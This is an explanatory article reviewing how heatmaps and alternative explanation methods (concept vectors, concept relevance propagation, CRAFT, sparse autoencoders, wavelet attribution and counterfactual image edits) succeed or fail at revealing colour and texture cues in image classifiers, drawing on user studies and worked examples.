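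This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is a correlation across only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. The network in the husky task followed a simple rule about the background, whereas the ResNet-50 may have confused the foxes for many unrelated reasons, in which case no explanation could have taught participants a rule. Colin and colleagues also didn't test which fox features the network used, so nobody knows whether participants missed a colour cue.

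### The same pattern in other studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared heatmaps with no explanation. Of these 47, 55.3% had at least one result that favoured the heatmaps, 29.8% had at least one that showed harm, and 70.2% had at least one that showed no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because many studies had several results. The benefits were most consistent when people had to find a bias in a network, which often means noticing that the heatmap highlights the wrong place.

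Two of the failures in the review are more relevant to colour and texture. In one study, heatmaps didn't help people estimate the age of faces. Müller suggests that people already knew where to look but not how to translate features such as wrinkles into an age. In the other study, people had to name a picture's category from the parts that a heatmap method had selected. They did this easily when a single object defined the category, but less well when it depended on global properties of the scene. These properties aren't necessarily colours, but like colours they are hard to assign to one place.

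*Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports similar evidence from interviews with 20 users of Merlin, a bird identification app, who looked at mock-ups of several kinds of explanation. A common complaint about the heatmaps was "It's just highlighting the bird", and one person asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Most participants preferred explanations that matched named or pictured parts of the bird.

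The researchers drew these heatmaps themselves, so the complaints aren't evidence of how the app works. But if a network recognised a species by the overall colour of its plumage, an accurate heatmap would also just highlight the bird.

One birdwatcher sometimes raised the brightness or contrast of a photograph before giving it to the app, having learned from experience that the app did badly when contrast was low. A heatmap of the dark original could hardly have shown that these changes would help.

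### Would a warning be enough?

These results could mean that heatmaps mislead people about global cues by making them forget about colour and lighting, or that the maps are harmless as long as people know they show only locations.

The drop in mentions of colour supports the first reading, and so does a chess study in Müller's review, in which players tended to miss important features of a position when the map did not highlight them. But no study here shows people reaching a false conclusion about a colour that a network was known to use.

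Two findings support the second reading. The maps slightly improved predictions in the cat and horse study, and the birdwatchers noticed unprompted that something was missing. Heatmaps also don't always do harm in practice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a network's predictions, and stayed about the same, at 88.5%, when they also saw SmoothGrad maps.

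However, the second reading depends on the warning, and none of these studies tested a warning about colour or lighting. General instruction doesn't seem to help much. Participants in the study by Kares and colleagues had to pass a quiz on how to read the maps, and 96% felt they understood how to use them. In the study of planted cues by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, telling people about a possible hidden cue didn't lower the median rating they gave a faulty classifier after seeing its heatmaps.

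Clinicians also missed errors that were much easier to see than a colour cue. The Hospitalist reports on an experiment in which more than 450 clinicians diagnosed patients from case notes and chest X-rays. They were 73% accurate on their own. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. Sarah Jabbour, one of the researchers, said the biased model's heatmaps highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness. The team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model.

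According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the irrelevant evidence included low bone density in patients over 80. A heatmap can highlight a bone, but it can't show that the model relied on the bone's density. If clinicians don't react when a heatmap highlights the wrong area, a note that heatmaps can't show colour probably won't protect them either.

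Even a warning that everyone understood could only stop people from concluding that colour didn't matter; they still wouldn't know whether it did.

An experiment could distinguish between the two readings by using two networks that produce nearly identical heatmaps, though only one network relies on colour. Participants would see the maps with or without a warning and predict whether recolouring a photograph would change each network's answer. If the first reading is right, people without the warning should expect recolouring to have little effect on either network's answer. If the warning works, people who receive it should say they can't tell.

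## Can importance be assigned to colours, textures and concepts instead of pixels?

An explanation can only show that a colour mattered if it assigns importance to the colour itself. The mathematics of attribution allows this, because the formulas divide a score among inputs, and those inputs don't have to be pixels.

The orange disc shows what a change of units can do. A classifier that measured R − G and one that measured only brightness inside a round window produced the same heatmap. Separate maps for red, green and blue distinguished them but were hard to read as colours. Suppose we describe each pixel with three different numbers that together contain the same information. With a black baseline, integrated gradients then gives each orange pixel these shares:

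| | Brightness, (R + G + B)/3 | Red minus green, R − G | Blue minus yellow, B − (R + G)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour classifier | 0 | 0.5/N | 0 |
| Round-window classifier | 0.5/N | 0 | 0 |

The table now shows which classifier used colour. The separate red map highlighted the grey background, but the colour classifier assigns it no importance.

This works so well because one of the new numbers is exactly what each classifier measures. It doesn't help with the two classifiers for yellow, one of which required red and green together (R × G) while the other averaged them. For a yellow pixel, the explanation still gives both classifiers the same shares, two-thirds for brightness and one-third for blue minus yellow. New units don't guarantee a faithful explanation either. When Clark and colleagues divided heat among hue, lightness and saturation, the share for lightness mostly followed how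 bright the picture was.

For a trained network, nobody knows the right units in advance, so the main problem is where to get them.

### A direction for "striped"

One option is to let the user choose. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, is the method behind the concept scores that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tried on planted cues. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it with questions such as whether stripes matter to the label "zebra". The user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. The calculation has four steps:

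1. Run both sets through the network and record the values in one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of values. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, v, points towards "striped".
3. For each zebra photograph x, calculate whether the class score would rise if the layer's values moved slightly in that direction.
4. Count the share of zebra photographs for which it would rise. This share is the TCAV score.

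The third step uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's values:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the layer's values and h for the rest of the network, up to the class score. Suppose the layer has only two values, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one photograph is (2, −0.5). Then S is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so moving the layer's values slightly towards "striped" would raise the class score. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The TCAV score counts only the sign of S, so 0.9 doesn't mean that stripes supply 90% of the evidence. If stripes had a tiny positive effect in every photograph, the TCAV score would be 1.

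Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They discard the concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, this test removed a high score for "dotted" on zebras. Among the results that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important of the textures they compared.

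Kim and colleagues also used TCAV on colours, and found that "red" was important to the "fire engine" class. Their linear classifiers recognised colours accurately in every layer they tested, while those for objects became more accurate in later layers. The network therefore still holds colour information in its later layers, although it doesn't necessarily use everything that a linear classifier can detect.

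To check TCAV against a known answer, researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. The captions were more reliable in some training sets than in others. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly how much each network relied on the photograph itself. The TCAV scores closely matched these results for cabs and cucumbers. When 50 people used heatmaps to judge whether the photograph or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that TCAV can separate an object from a caption, but separating a colour from the object that has it is harder.

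### When "red" also means "triangle"

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining Explainability* with artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. They trained one network on pictures in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. They trained a second network on pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes. For this network, "red" also had a high score, although the label still depended only on stripes and triangles.

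They call this entanglement because the direction for "red" had become similar to the direction for "triangle". They consider the score for "red" misleading, since the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles.

That argument rules out a network that needs red, but not one that uses red as extra evidence. In the second set of pictures, anything red was a triangle, so a network could learn to raise the score slightly when a picture contains red and still recognise blue triangles. Testing the network on a red striped square would help show whether it does this. A high score for a colour isn't enough to tell whether a network uses the colour or a shape associated with it, and such associations are common in ordinary photographs. The direction for a colour can also include the absence of other colours, as "red" in these networks also meant "not blue" and "not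 green".

TCAV scores can also depend on the layer. In a ResNet-50, stripes appeared to support "tiger" and "leopard" when tested in a late layer, but appeared to make no difference in earlier layers. Linear classifiers could recognise stripes with over 96% accuracy in all of these layers. For 14% of the class-concept pairs that Nicolson and colleagues tested on ImageNet, the results from at least a quarter of the layers contradicted those from the others. They recommend testing several layers and checking which concepts have similar directions.

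The user also has to think of the concept first, so someone who never tests "green background" will not learn that it matters. Even the right guess can fail, as it did with the planted blur. Specialist concepts can be hard for the linear classifier to learn. Nicolson and colleagues' classifiers reached accuracies of only 50% to 65% when distinguishing medical features of skin lesions from random pictures.

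*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reduces computing time by replacing the linear classifier with a direction that points from the average of all the pictures to the average of the concept pictures. On a ResNet-50, this took 1.1 seconds per direction, compared with 135.4 for the usual method, so 500 repetitions would take about 9 minutes instead of 19 hours. The two methods produced similar directions. The user still has to collect examples, and Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 per concept.

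Their results for "ladybug" show how much people still have to interpret. "Polka-dotted" was important, as one would expect, but so was "striped" in later layers. They suspect that the stripes were blades of grass.

### One heatmap per detector

Concept relevance propagation takes its units from the network, so nobody has to guess them in advance. It is the method with which Achtibat and colleagues separated the detectors behind three identical-looking portrait heatmaps. It runs LRP backwards from the class score as usual, but at a chosen layer it lets relevance through only one detector:

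relevance passed from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ if j belongs to the chosen detector, otherwise 0

In the earlier LRP example, an orange-colour detector had a relevance of 9, a round-edge detector 3 and a blue-colour detector −4. Running the basic rule separately for each detector would produce three heatmaps with those totals. Adding them together would give the ordinary heatmap, with its total of 8.

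Each heatmap shows where its detector mattered, but the detectors have no names, so Achtibat and colleagues show what each one detects by collecting the pictures in which it was most relevant to a prediction and cropping them to the relevant part. They prefer this to the usual practice of choosing the pictures in which the detector responded most strongly, because a strong response may not affect the label. In one network, four detectors responded to buttons. Two for round buttons supported the label "remote control", one for keyboard layouts counted against it, and the fourth responded but had no effect on it.

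The detector for the red spot on the Northern Flicker's head was also relevant to a red stripe in its tail feathers. The spot and the stripe have different shapes, which makes it more likely that the detector responds to colour. Concept relevance propagation also found the dots in the plumage, so it can reveal both colours and textures, provided the network has a reasonably separate detector for each. But "red spot" is the researchers' interpretation of a few pictures, and someone else might have focused on the shape.

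A heatmap for the label "safe" had highlighted a watermark, and the detectors responsible seemed to respond to white strokes in writing. The researchers set the 20 most relevant detectors in that area to zero and found that they helped the prediction but weren't essential to it. One of them also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so "watermark" would have been too narrow a name for it.

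Achtibat and colleagues trained two networks for a user study, only one of which relied on a black border around the picture. Participants, 25 for each explanation method, used the explanations to decide whether the border had affected the prediction. The table shows how often they were right.

| | The network used the border | The network didn't use the border |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
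| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

This is a clear advantage, but participants already knew which cue to look for, and a border has an obvious location. They also rated these explanations the least clear. The integrated gradients group was the most confident, even though it did little better than guessing.

Computing a heatmap for one detector takes about as long as a single backward pass. The human work is greater, since a layer can have hundreds of detectors and someone has to interpret the relevant ones. A concept may also be spread over several detectors.

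### Concepts from recurring patches

CRAFT, the method that found "dirt" and "ski pants" behind the label "shovel", looks for combinations of detectors. Fel and colleagues take the pictures to which a network gave a certain label, cut them into crops and record the network's responses to each crop. They arrange these in a table A, with one row per crop, and approximate it with two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers:

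A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, described as a pattern of detector responses, and U records how much of each concept a crop contains. One crop might be 0.8 parts "dirt" and 0.3 parts "ski pants". If a concept looks like a mixture of different things, CRAFT can split it by repeating the process in an earlier layer with the 10% of crops that contain the most of it.

To measure importance, Fel and colleagues randomly weaken the concepts and see how much the class score varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of this variation that involves it, either alone or together with other concepts. Suppose the score is 6M₁ + 2M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are random strengths between 0 and 1. The two concepts contribute to the variation in proportion to 6² = 36 and 2² = 4, so their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The first concept's index is nine times the second's, although it can add only three times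 as many points to the score.

In a test with more than 100,000 pictures, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. This supports the Sobol ranking, but the researchers removed the concepts from the network's internal values, so the test doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly.

CRAFT's concepts are often things. For "chain saw", they appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. A concept such as vegetation includes a green colour and a leafy texture, and the crops show both. CRAFT can therefore identify a material or a surface, but it can't easily show whether its colour or its texture mattered. A colour cast over all the pictures would be even harder to find, because every crop would contain it.

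Fel and colleagues also repeated the user study in which Colin and colleagues had found that heatmaps helped with huskies but not with foxes. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests.

| | No explanation | Grad-CAM | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 82.5% | 94.5% |
| Plant families | 75.2% | 82.6% | 86.1% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 53.7% | 52.2% |

The first row shows how useful it can be to see what a network has recognised as well as where. The last row is a problem for the theory that heatmaps failed on foxes because they don't show what to look for. CRAFT is supposed to show what to look for, but people did no better with it than without an explanation. Either CRAFT didn't isolate the ear shape or coat colour that mattered, or there was no rule to learn.

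### Features that fire away from their evidence

Sparse autoencoders look for concepts on a larger scale. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, small network to rewrite a layer's values h as a much longer list of features z, most of which are zero for any given patch. Training minimises two quantities together:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zₖ

The first term measures the error in ĥ, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the layer's values, and the second penalises active features. λ sets the balance between them. If training goes well, each feature responds to one recognisable pattern, such as an object part or a texture.

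People usually name a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that this can badly mislead in transformers, whose layers mix information from across the whole picture. In the transformer CLIP, a feature they named "despair" was most active on an empty patch of floor, although the evidence for it was elsewhere in the picture, in spilled pills and a frowning face.

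To find the evidence for a feature in an image, researchers applied attribution methods to the feature's activity. They tested the results by starting with a blank picture and restoring patches in order of importance. The feature's activity rose much faster when they restored the patches chosen by attribution than when they restored the patches where the feature had been most active. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) adapted for transformers worked best.

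Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Such misplaced features were rare in early layers but made up about 14% at layer 22. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports a related pattern in DINO, another vision transformer. For many ImageNet classes, one of the most important concepts is active almost everywhere except on the object, but disappears when the object is removed.

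These features are especially misleading about colour. If a feature is active on the grass around a rabbit, a person will probably name it "green" or "grass", when it may be responding to the rabbit elsewhere in the picture. Anyone who finds an apparent colour feature should therefore trace what activates it before naming it.

Sparse autoencoders could contain features for colours and textures, but Han and colleagues' examples are mostly faces, moods and combinations such as "knight in armour". Their test shows what activates a feature, but not whether the feature affects a classifier's label. Training also takes a lot of compute. Han and colleagues used 500 million image patches to train an autoencoder for each layer, and tracing a feature then requires a forward and a backward pass.

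### Separate networks for shape, texture and colour

The methods so far may or may not find a colour. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, guarantee one by building it into the design. They cut the object out of each photograph and make three reduced pictures of it:

- **Shape** is a map of the object's estimated depth, without surface colour or pattern.
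- **Texture** consists of four patches from inside the object, converted to grey and joined together.
- **Colour** is a scrambled version of the object that destroys its layout but keeps its overall colours.

A separate ResNet-18 learns to classify each kind of picture. Ge and colleagues then freeze the three networks and train a small network to combine their outputs, V. The contribution of shape to a class with probability p is:

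shape contribution = ReLU(Σ (∂p/∂V_shape) × V_shape)

The formulas for texture and colour are the same. The calculation is close to Grad-CAM's, but it produces one number per property instead of a map.

They tested this on three groups of ImageNet categories that they expected to depend mainly on shape, texture or colour. In each group, the expected property received the most credit. Texture received 65% in the texture group, and colour received 70% in the colour group. In the shape group, texture received 34% and colour 19%, leaving 47% for shape.

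A total of 109 people also tried to recognise the reduced pictures. Each cell gives the network's accuracy, then people's.

| Categories chosen for | Shape picture | Texture picture | Colour picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90% / 90.0% | 84% / 49.0% | 71% / 16.8% |
| Texture | 64% / 33.1% | 81% / 40.0% | 65% / 11.1% |
| Colour | 70% / 32.3% | 73% / 19.7% | 82% / 46.5% |

People and the network both did best with the property for which the researchers had chosen the categories. But the network identified 71% of the shape group from scrambled colour pictures, on which people scored only 16.8%. The scrambling may have left some texture as well as colour. It treats a picture as a sum of waves and randomises their positions but keeps their strengths. These strengths depend on how much fine or coarse detail the picture has in each direction, which is part of texture. Plain colour histograms,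 which lack this information, gave worse results.

The main objection is that this system explains a different network. Each part has to learn from its own reduced picture, so the colour network will use colour even if an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the same photographs would ignore it. Each property alone was often enough for a correct answer, so the credit each one receives also depends on how the combining network happened to weigh overlapping evidence.

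The results are better understood as a description of the pictures, because they can't establish what an existing classifier does. Ge and colleagues found that colour was the most useful property in a collection of bird species with similar shapes and feathers, so a bird classifier could well rely on colour. If it does, its heatmaps would leave out something important. Separating the object from its background also removes cues such as snow, and each new collection requires training four networks.

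### Scales and shapes as units

It is also possible to keep the original classifier and divide the picture differently. Wavelet attribution assigns credit to details of different sizes. A wavelet transform rewrites a picture as a set of numbers, each of which describes the contrast at one position, scale and orientation. The simplest version replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average and half their difference:

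average = (x₁ + x₂)/2, half-difference = (x₁ − x₂)/2

Repeating this on the averages gives the contrast at coarser scales. No information is lost, so the classifier's score can be divided among these numbers instead of the pixels.

With a black baseline, a classifier that measured contrast and one that measured brightness had identical heatmaps for the black and white stripes. In each pair of stripes, the average and the half-difference are both 0.5. When applied to these values, integrated gradients assigns the contrast classifier's entire score to the differences and the brightness classifier's entire score to the averages. The contrast classifier's result is the same with a black, white or grey baseline. If the stripes were twice as wide, the credit would move to the next scale.

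Wavelet attribution can therefore show that fine detail mattered, but it can't identify the texture, because fur and a single sharp whisker both consist of fine detail. Showing colour requires running the transform on separate colour measurements, such as red minus green. Blur is still difficult to show because a blurred picture has fine-scale values near zero, which get almost no credit when the baseline is also zero, even if the classifier responded to the missing detail. The transform is fast and adds little computation to the attribution method.

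*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses SHAP to assign importance to shapes instead of pixels. The method finds connected regions that are darker or lighter than their surroundings, including regions nested inside others. It assigns each region one of eight sizes and one of six types: elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex. It then replaces random sets of shapes with grey and uses Kernel SHAP to estimate how much each shape contributed to the prediction. The result can be a heatmap or a sentence stating, for example, that a large elongated structure and a small circle supported the prediction.

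On ImageNet, MorphoSHAP took 0.13 seconds per picture and scored best of eleven methods in tests that restored or removed the most important areas. In a study, 43 people chose its explanations as the easiest to interpret in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM's in 15.2%. But those tests check only the places a method marks as important, and the participants' preference doesn't show that they understood the classifier better.

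The vocabulary has no words for colour or texture, and Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when a prediction relies on fine textures. Its descriptions could also mislead. If it detected the orange disc as one shape, it would report that a large circle supported the prediction, although that classifier ignores shape. It could also describe a field in a satellite picture as a rectangle when the classifier had relied on the texture of the crops.

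Prabhakaran and colleagues note that users can add categories to the vocabulary. Adding colour words would make a description more complete, as in "large orange circle". It would not make the explanation more specific, because turning a shape grey still hides all its cues at once.

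## Can edited images show the cues that heatmaps miss?

Unlike covering a patch, some edits change only one property of a picture. If removing the colour from a photograph lowers the score for "fox", the colour probably mattered, and there is no need to infer this from the shape of a highlighted patch. Researchers have applied such edits to whole datasets, but the same edits can also test a single prediction.

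### A test for one photograph

The test needs only image-editing software and access to the class score:

1. Record the class score of the original photograph.
2. Make several copies and change one property in each. Turn one copy grey, rotate the hues of others by different angles, even out the lighting of another, and cut another into tiles and shuffle them.
3. Record how far each copy's score differs from the original score.
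4. Make a control for each edit that disturbs the picture but leaves the property alone, such as drawing the tile borders onto the unshuffled photograph.
5. Repeat any edit that mattered on other photographs with the same label, and check that the score moves in the same direction.

After an edit, the classifier's score is more informative than its label, because a second cue can keep the label the same when the first is gone. A heatmap can also guide the edits. Changing the hue only inside the hottest region, and then only outside it, tests how much the score depends on colour in each area.

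The table shows such a test on the orange disc and its two classifiers, which have identical heatmaps. One classifier measures red minus green, and the other measures brightness inside a round window.

| Edit | Disc's new colour | Score of the colour classifier | Score of the round-window classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Orange (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Grey, plain average of the channels | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.2 |
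| Grey, common software formula | (0.59, 0.59, 0.59) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Hue rotated by 120° | Green (0, 1, 0.5) | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Hue rotated by 240° | Violet (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Most of these edits separate the classifiers immediately, but two in the table can mislead. Rotating the hue from orange to violet leaves the gap between red and green unchanged, so someone who tried only that edit would wrongly conclude that colour didn't matter. The common formula for grey gives extra weight to green, which makes the disc lighter and raises the round-window classifier's score, even though that classifier doesn't use colour.

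Shuffling works similarly for texture. If we shuffle the pixels of the black and white stripes, the contrast classifier's score falls from 1 to about 0.5, while the brightness classifier's score stays at 1.

### When an edit misleads

Most training sets contain nothing like a fox photo turned grey or a shuffled image of a bird, so the classifier's score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because the classifier relied on the property that was removed. Milder edits and controls help, but even an edit that looks completely natural can change the prediction by accident.

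Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, measured how often this happens. They wrote software that draws two imaginary animals made of blocks. Peeky has a pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has them moved outwards. When the leg position was ambiguous, the animal's colour gave extra information about which one it was. The shape of the blocks was associated with the leg position but added no further information, while background colour and posture were random.

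Software draws the pictures, so Sixt and colleagues could change one attribute and leave everything else unchanged. The last column shows how much of the change in the network's score a straight line can explain. A value of 1 means the attribute always changes the score in a predictable direction.

| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | Predictability of the change (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
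| Animal's colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Bending the body flipped almost as many predictions as changing the blocks did, but in no consistent direction. A flipped prediction on one photograph is therefore weak evidence, which is why the fifth step of the test matters.

### Teaching a network to make the edit

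Simple edits work only for properties that someone can describe in a formula, and no simple formula makes a cloudy lung look clear or removes an irregular pattern from a mole. Someone also has to guess which property to test. Generated counterfactual images are meant to solve both problems by using a second network to find a change that flips the classifier's answer.

The edited image has to look plausible as well as change the classifier's answer. Following the gradient of the class score usually alters scattered pixels by amounts too small to see, like the changes that made a classifier label a panda a "busby". *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains the decisions of fake-image detectors, notes that if the changes aren't visible and plausible, the method is just an adversarial attack, a way of fooling the classifier.

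Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *GANterfactual*, adapted a system that translates one kind of picture into another. They first trained a classifier to separate normal chest X-rays from ones with lung opacity, a cloudiness that often indicates pneumonia. Then they trained two generators, one to turn normal X-rays into pneumonia X-rays and one to do the reverse. Training balances four demands:

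- **Realism:** two further networks try to tell generated X-rays from real ones, and the generators learn to fool them.
- **Return:** an X-ray that passes through both generators should come back unchanged, which discourages unnecessary edits.
- **Identity:** an X-ray that already belongs to the target class should stay the same.
- **Flipping:** the classifier has to assign the edited X-ray to the other class.

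The fourth demand is what Mertes and colleagues added. For a normal X-ray x and its edited version G(x), the penalty is:

flipping penalty = ‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖²

C gives the classifier's probabilities for "normal" and "pneumonia". If they are 0.3 and 0.7 for the edited X-ray, the penalty is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and it reaches zero only when the classifier is certain of pneumonia.

The published version, *GANterfactual* (2022), reports that 94.7% of the edits flipped the classifier's answer. Without the flipping penalty, the figure was only 37.8%. That version of the system had learned how the two groups of X-rays differ, which isn't necessarily what the classifier uses to tell them apart.

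Latent Shift is simpler and works with a classifier that already exists. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder E compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers z and a decoder D rebuilds the picture from it. They move z in the direction that raises the classifier's score f and decode the result:

z_λ = z + λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z, edited picture = D(z_λ)

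Negative values of λ remove the evidence and positive values exaggerate it. A series of values makes a short video in which, for example, an enlarged heart shrinks. Because the decoder produces every frame, the picture can change only in ways the decoder can draw. This prevents most changes that would affect the classifier but that people couldn't see. However, when Cohen and colleagues made the compressed list too short, small features such as the ribs disappeared. A fine texture that the decoder can't reproduce will never appear in the explanation, even if the classifier depends on it.

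Newer methods mostly use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. According to *Counter-DECEIVR*, the DiME method uses the classifier's gradients to steer this process towards another label. ACE steers the process twice, using the areas that changed most the first time as a mask for the second.

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, combine diffusion with the idea behind Latent Shift. Their system, MoPaDi, works in four steps:

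1. An encoder summarises a small square of a tissue slide in 512 numbers.
2. The diffusion model runs backwards to find the noise that, together with those numbers, recreates the square.
3. The software shifts the 512 numbers in the direction that raises the score for the target class.
4. The diffusion model rebuilds the square from the same noise and the shifted numbers.

Keeping the noise preserves details unrelated to the shift. However, the classifiers in this study worked from the same 512 numbers, so the researchers were explaining classifiers they had built around the image generator rather than a network that someone else had trained.

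Edited images can look realistic. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly distinguish its edited retinal images from real ones. But a realistic edit doesn't necessarily explain the classifier or teach people anything.

### Guessing what a pneumonia classifier will answer

*GANterfactual* tested what people learn from its edits with 118 participants, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each saw explanations from LRP, LIME or the paper's own method for 12 X-rays, half of which the classifier had labelled correctly. Participants moved a slider to fade from the original X-ray to the heatmap or edited version, then guessed the classifier's label. At the end, they described what they thought the classifier used to decide.

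The table shows the advantage of edited X-rays in standard deviations, where the researchers count anything above 0.8 as large.

| | Compared with LRP | Compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the classifier's answer | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what it relied on | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | No significant difference |

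People shown heatmaps often named places instead of cloudiness. One wrote, "The Abdomen seems to be an area of focus". The researchers point out that the evidence for clear and cloudy lungs appears in the same places, so a heatmap can't show which of the two the classifier found.

The task itself partly explains the largest advantage. An edited X-ray always moves towards the opposite answer, so a participant who sees the lungs become clearer can work out that the classifier had said "pneumonia" without understanding anything else about the classifier. The written descriptions are better evidence, and they showed a smaller but still substantial advantage. But the researchers counted cloudiness as the right answer because of how they had chosen the training pictures, and didn't confirm it with a separate edit. The study also had no group without explanations.

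### Two radiologists and 240 predictions

Experts gained much less in the study by Cohen and colleagues. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in each of 240 predictions. The network had predicted one of six findings in each X-ray, and half of these predictions were false. The radiologists saw every X-ray twice, once with three gradient-based heatmaps and once with a Latent Shift video and its heatmap.

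The videos raised experts' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on average (p = 0.01). They should have lowered confidence in false predictions, but it rose by 0.04 points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.57). Such a small gain has limited value in a clinic when the videos don't also help experts reject false predictions.

Some findings differed from the average. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same experiment, gives the results for "mass", a large abnormal spot. Confidence rose by 0.25 for correct reports and fell by 0.15 for false ones. In some false reports, the network had labelled a port, an implanted device for giving drugs, as a mass. The video made the port shrink, which exposed the mistake. But a port has a clear outline, so this example provides little evidence about textures. The experiment also had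 only two readers, so the results may not hold for other radiologists.

### A planted colour and a plain grid of pictures

Sixt and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether edited images reveal a colour cue, using the network they had trained on Peeky and Stretchy. They asked 240 people which of five attributes were relevant to the network's classifications, and kept the answers of the 192 who had understood the task. One group saw rows of edited pictures in which an animal gradually changed from one class to the other. Another saw example pictures with highlighted regions marking concepts that software had found.

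The third group saw a baseline with no explanation method, a grid of 50 ordinary pictures sorted by the network's score from "very certain" of Peeky to "very certain" of Stretchy. The table shows the share of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

| | Edited pictures | Sorted grid | Highlighted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five attributes | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |
| Leg position (relevant) | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
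| Animal's colour (relevant) | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape of the blocks (relevant) | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background colour (irrelevant) | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |

Overall, the edited pictures were not significantly better than the grid, but they helped people find the colour cue. Many grid users missed it because they expected every Peeky to be blue if colour mattered. The highlighted concepts did worst, partly for the same reason heatmaps do badly. One participant complained that when the whole animal lit up, "it could be because of color, shape or rotation".

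The edited images also led 12 people to a new mistake. The backgrounds changed very slightly in colour, and these people concluded that the background was relevant. A separate network measured the change at 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. People can therefore mistake a change for an explanation even when it has almost nothing to do with the prediction.

The grid shows that looking at a classifier's answers for many ordinary pictures takes almost no effort. These animals are much simpler than photographs, though, so a grid of photographs would contain far more differences to sort through.

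### Tissue and blood cells

Doctors often identify disease by the colour and texture of tissue. In *Deep Transfer Learning for Texture Classification in Colorectal Cancer Histology*, Jayachandran and Ghosh (2020) trained a network to sort 5,000 pictures of bowel tissue into eight types, and it classified 96.2% of the test pictures correctly. They first adjusted the colours of all the pictures to match one slide, because stains and scanners vary. Their Grad-CAM maps highlight the parts of the tissue that affected each answer, but don't show which texture the network recognised there or whether any remaining differences in stain affected the answer.

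Sulley and Tranesh (2026), in *An interpretable deep learning framework for multiclass bone marrow cytomorphology classification*, had a similar problem with 21 types of bone marrow cell. Grad-CAM marked the nucleus and the material around it. They describe these maps as highlighting the texture of the chromatin, the DNA-carrying material in the nucleus, and the graininess of the rest of the cell. But heat on a nucleus could equally reflect its size, outline or darkness, and they acknowledge that the maps don't provide causal explanations. They also applied SHAP to 1,536 numbers inside the network and found that a few mattered most, but these numbers aren't labelled with particular visual features.

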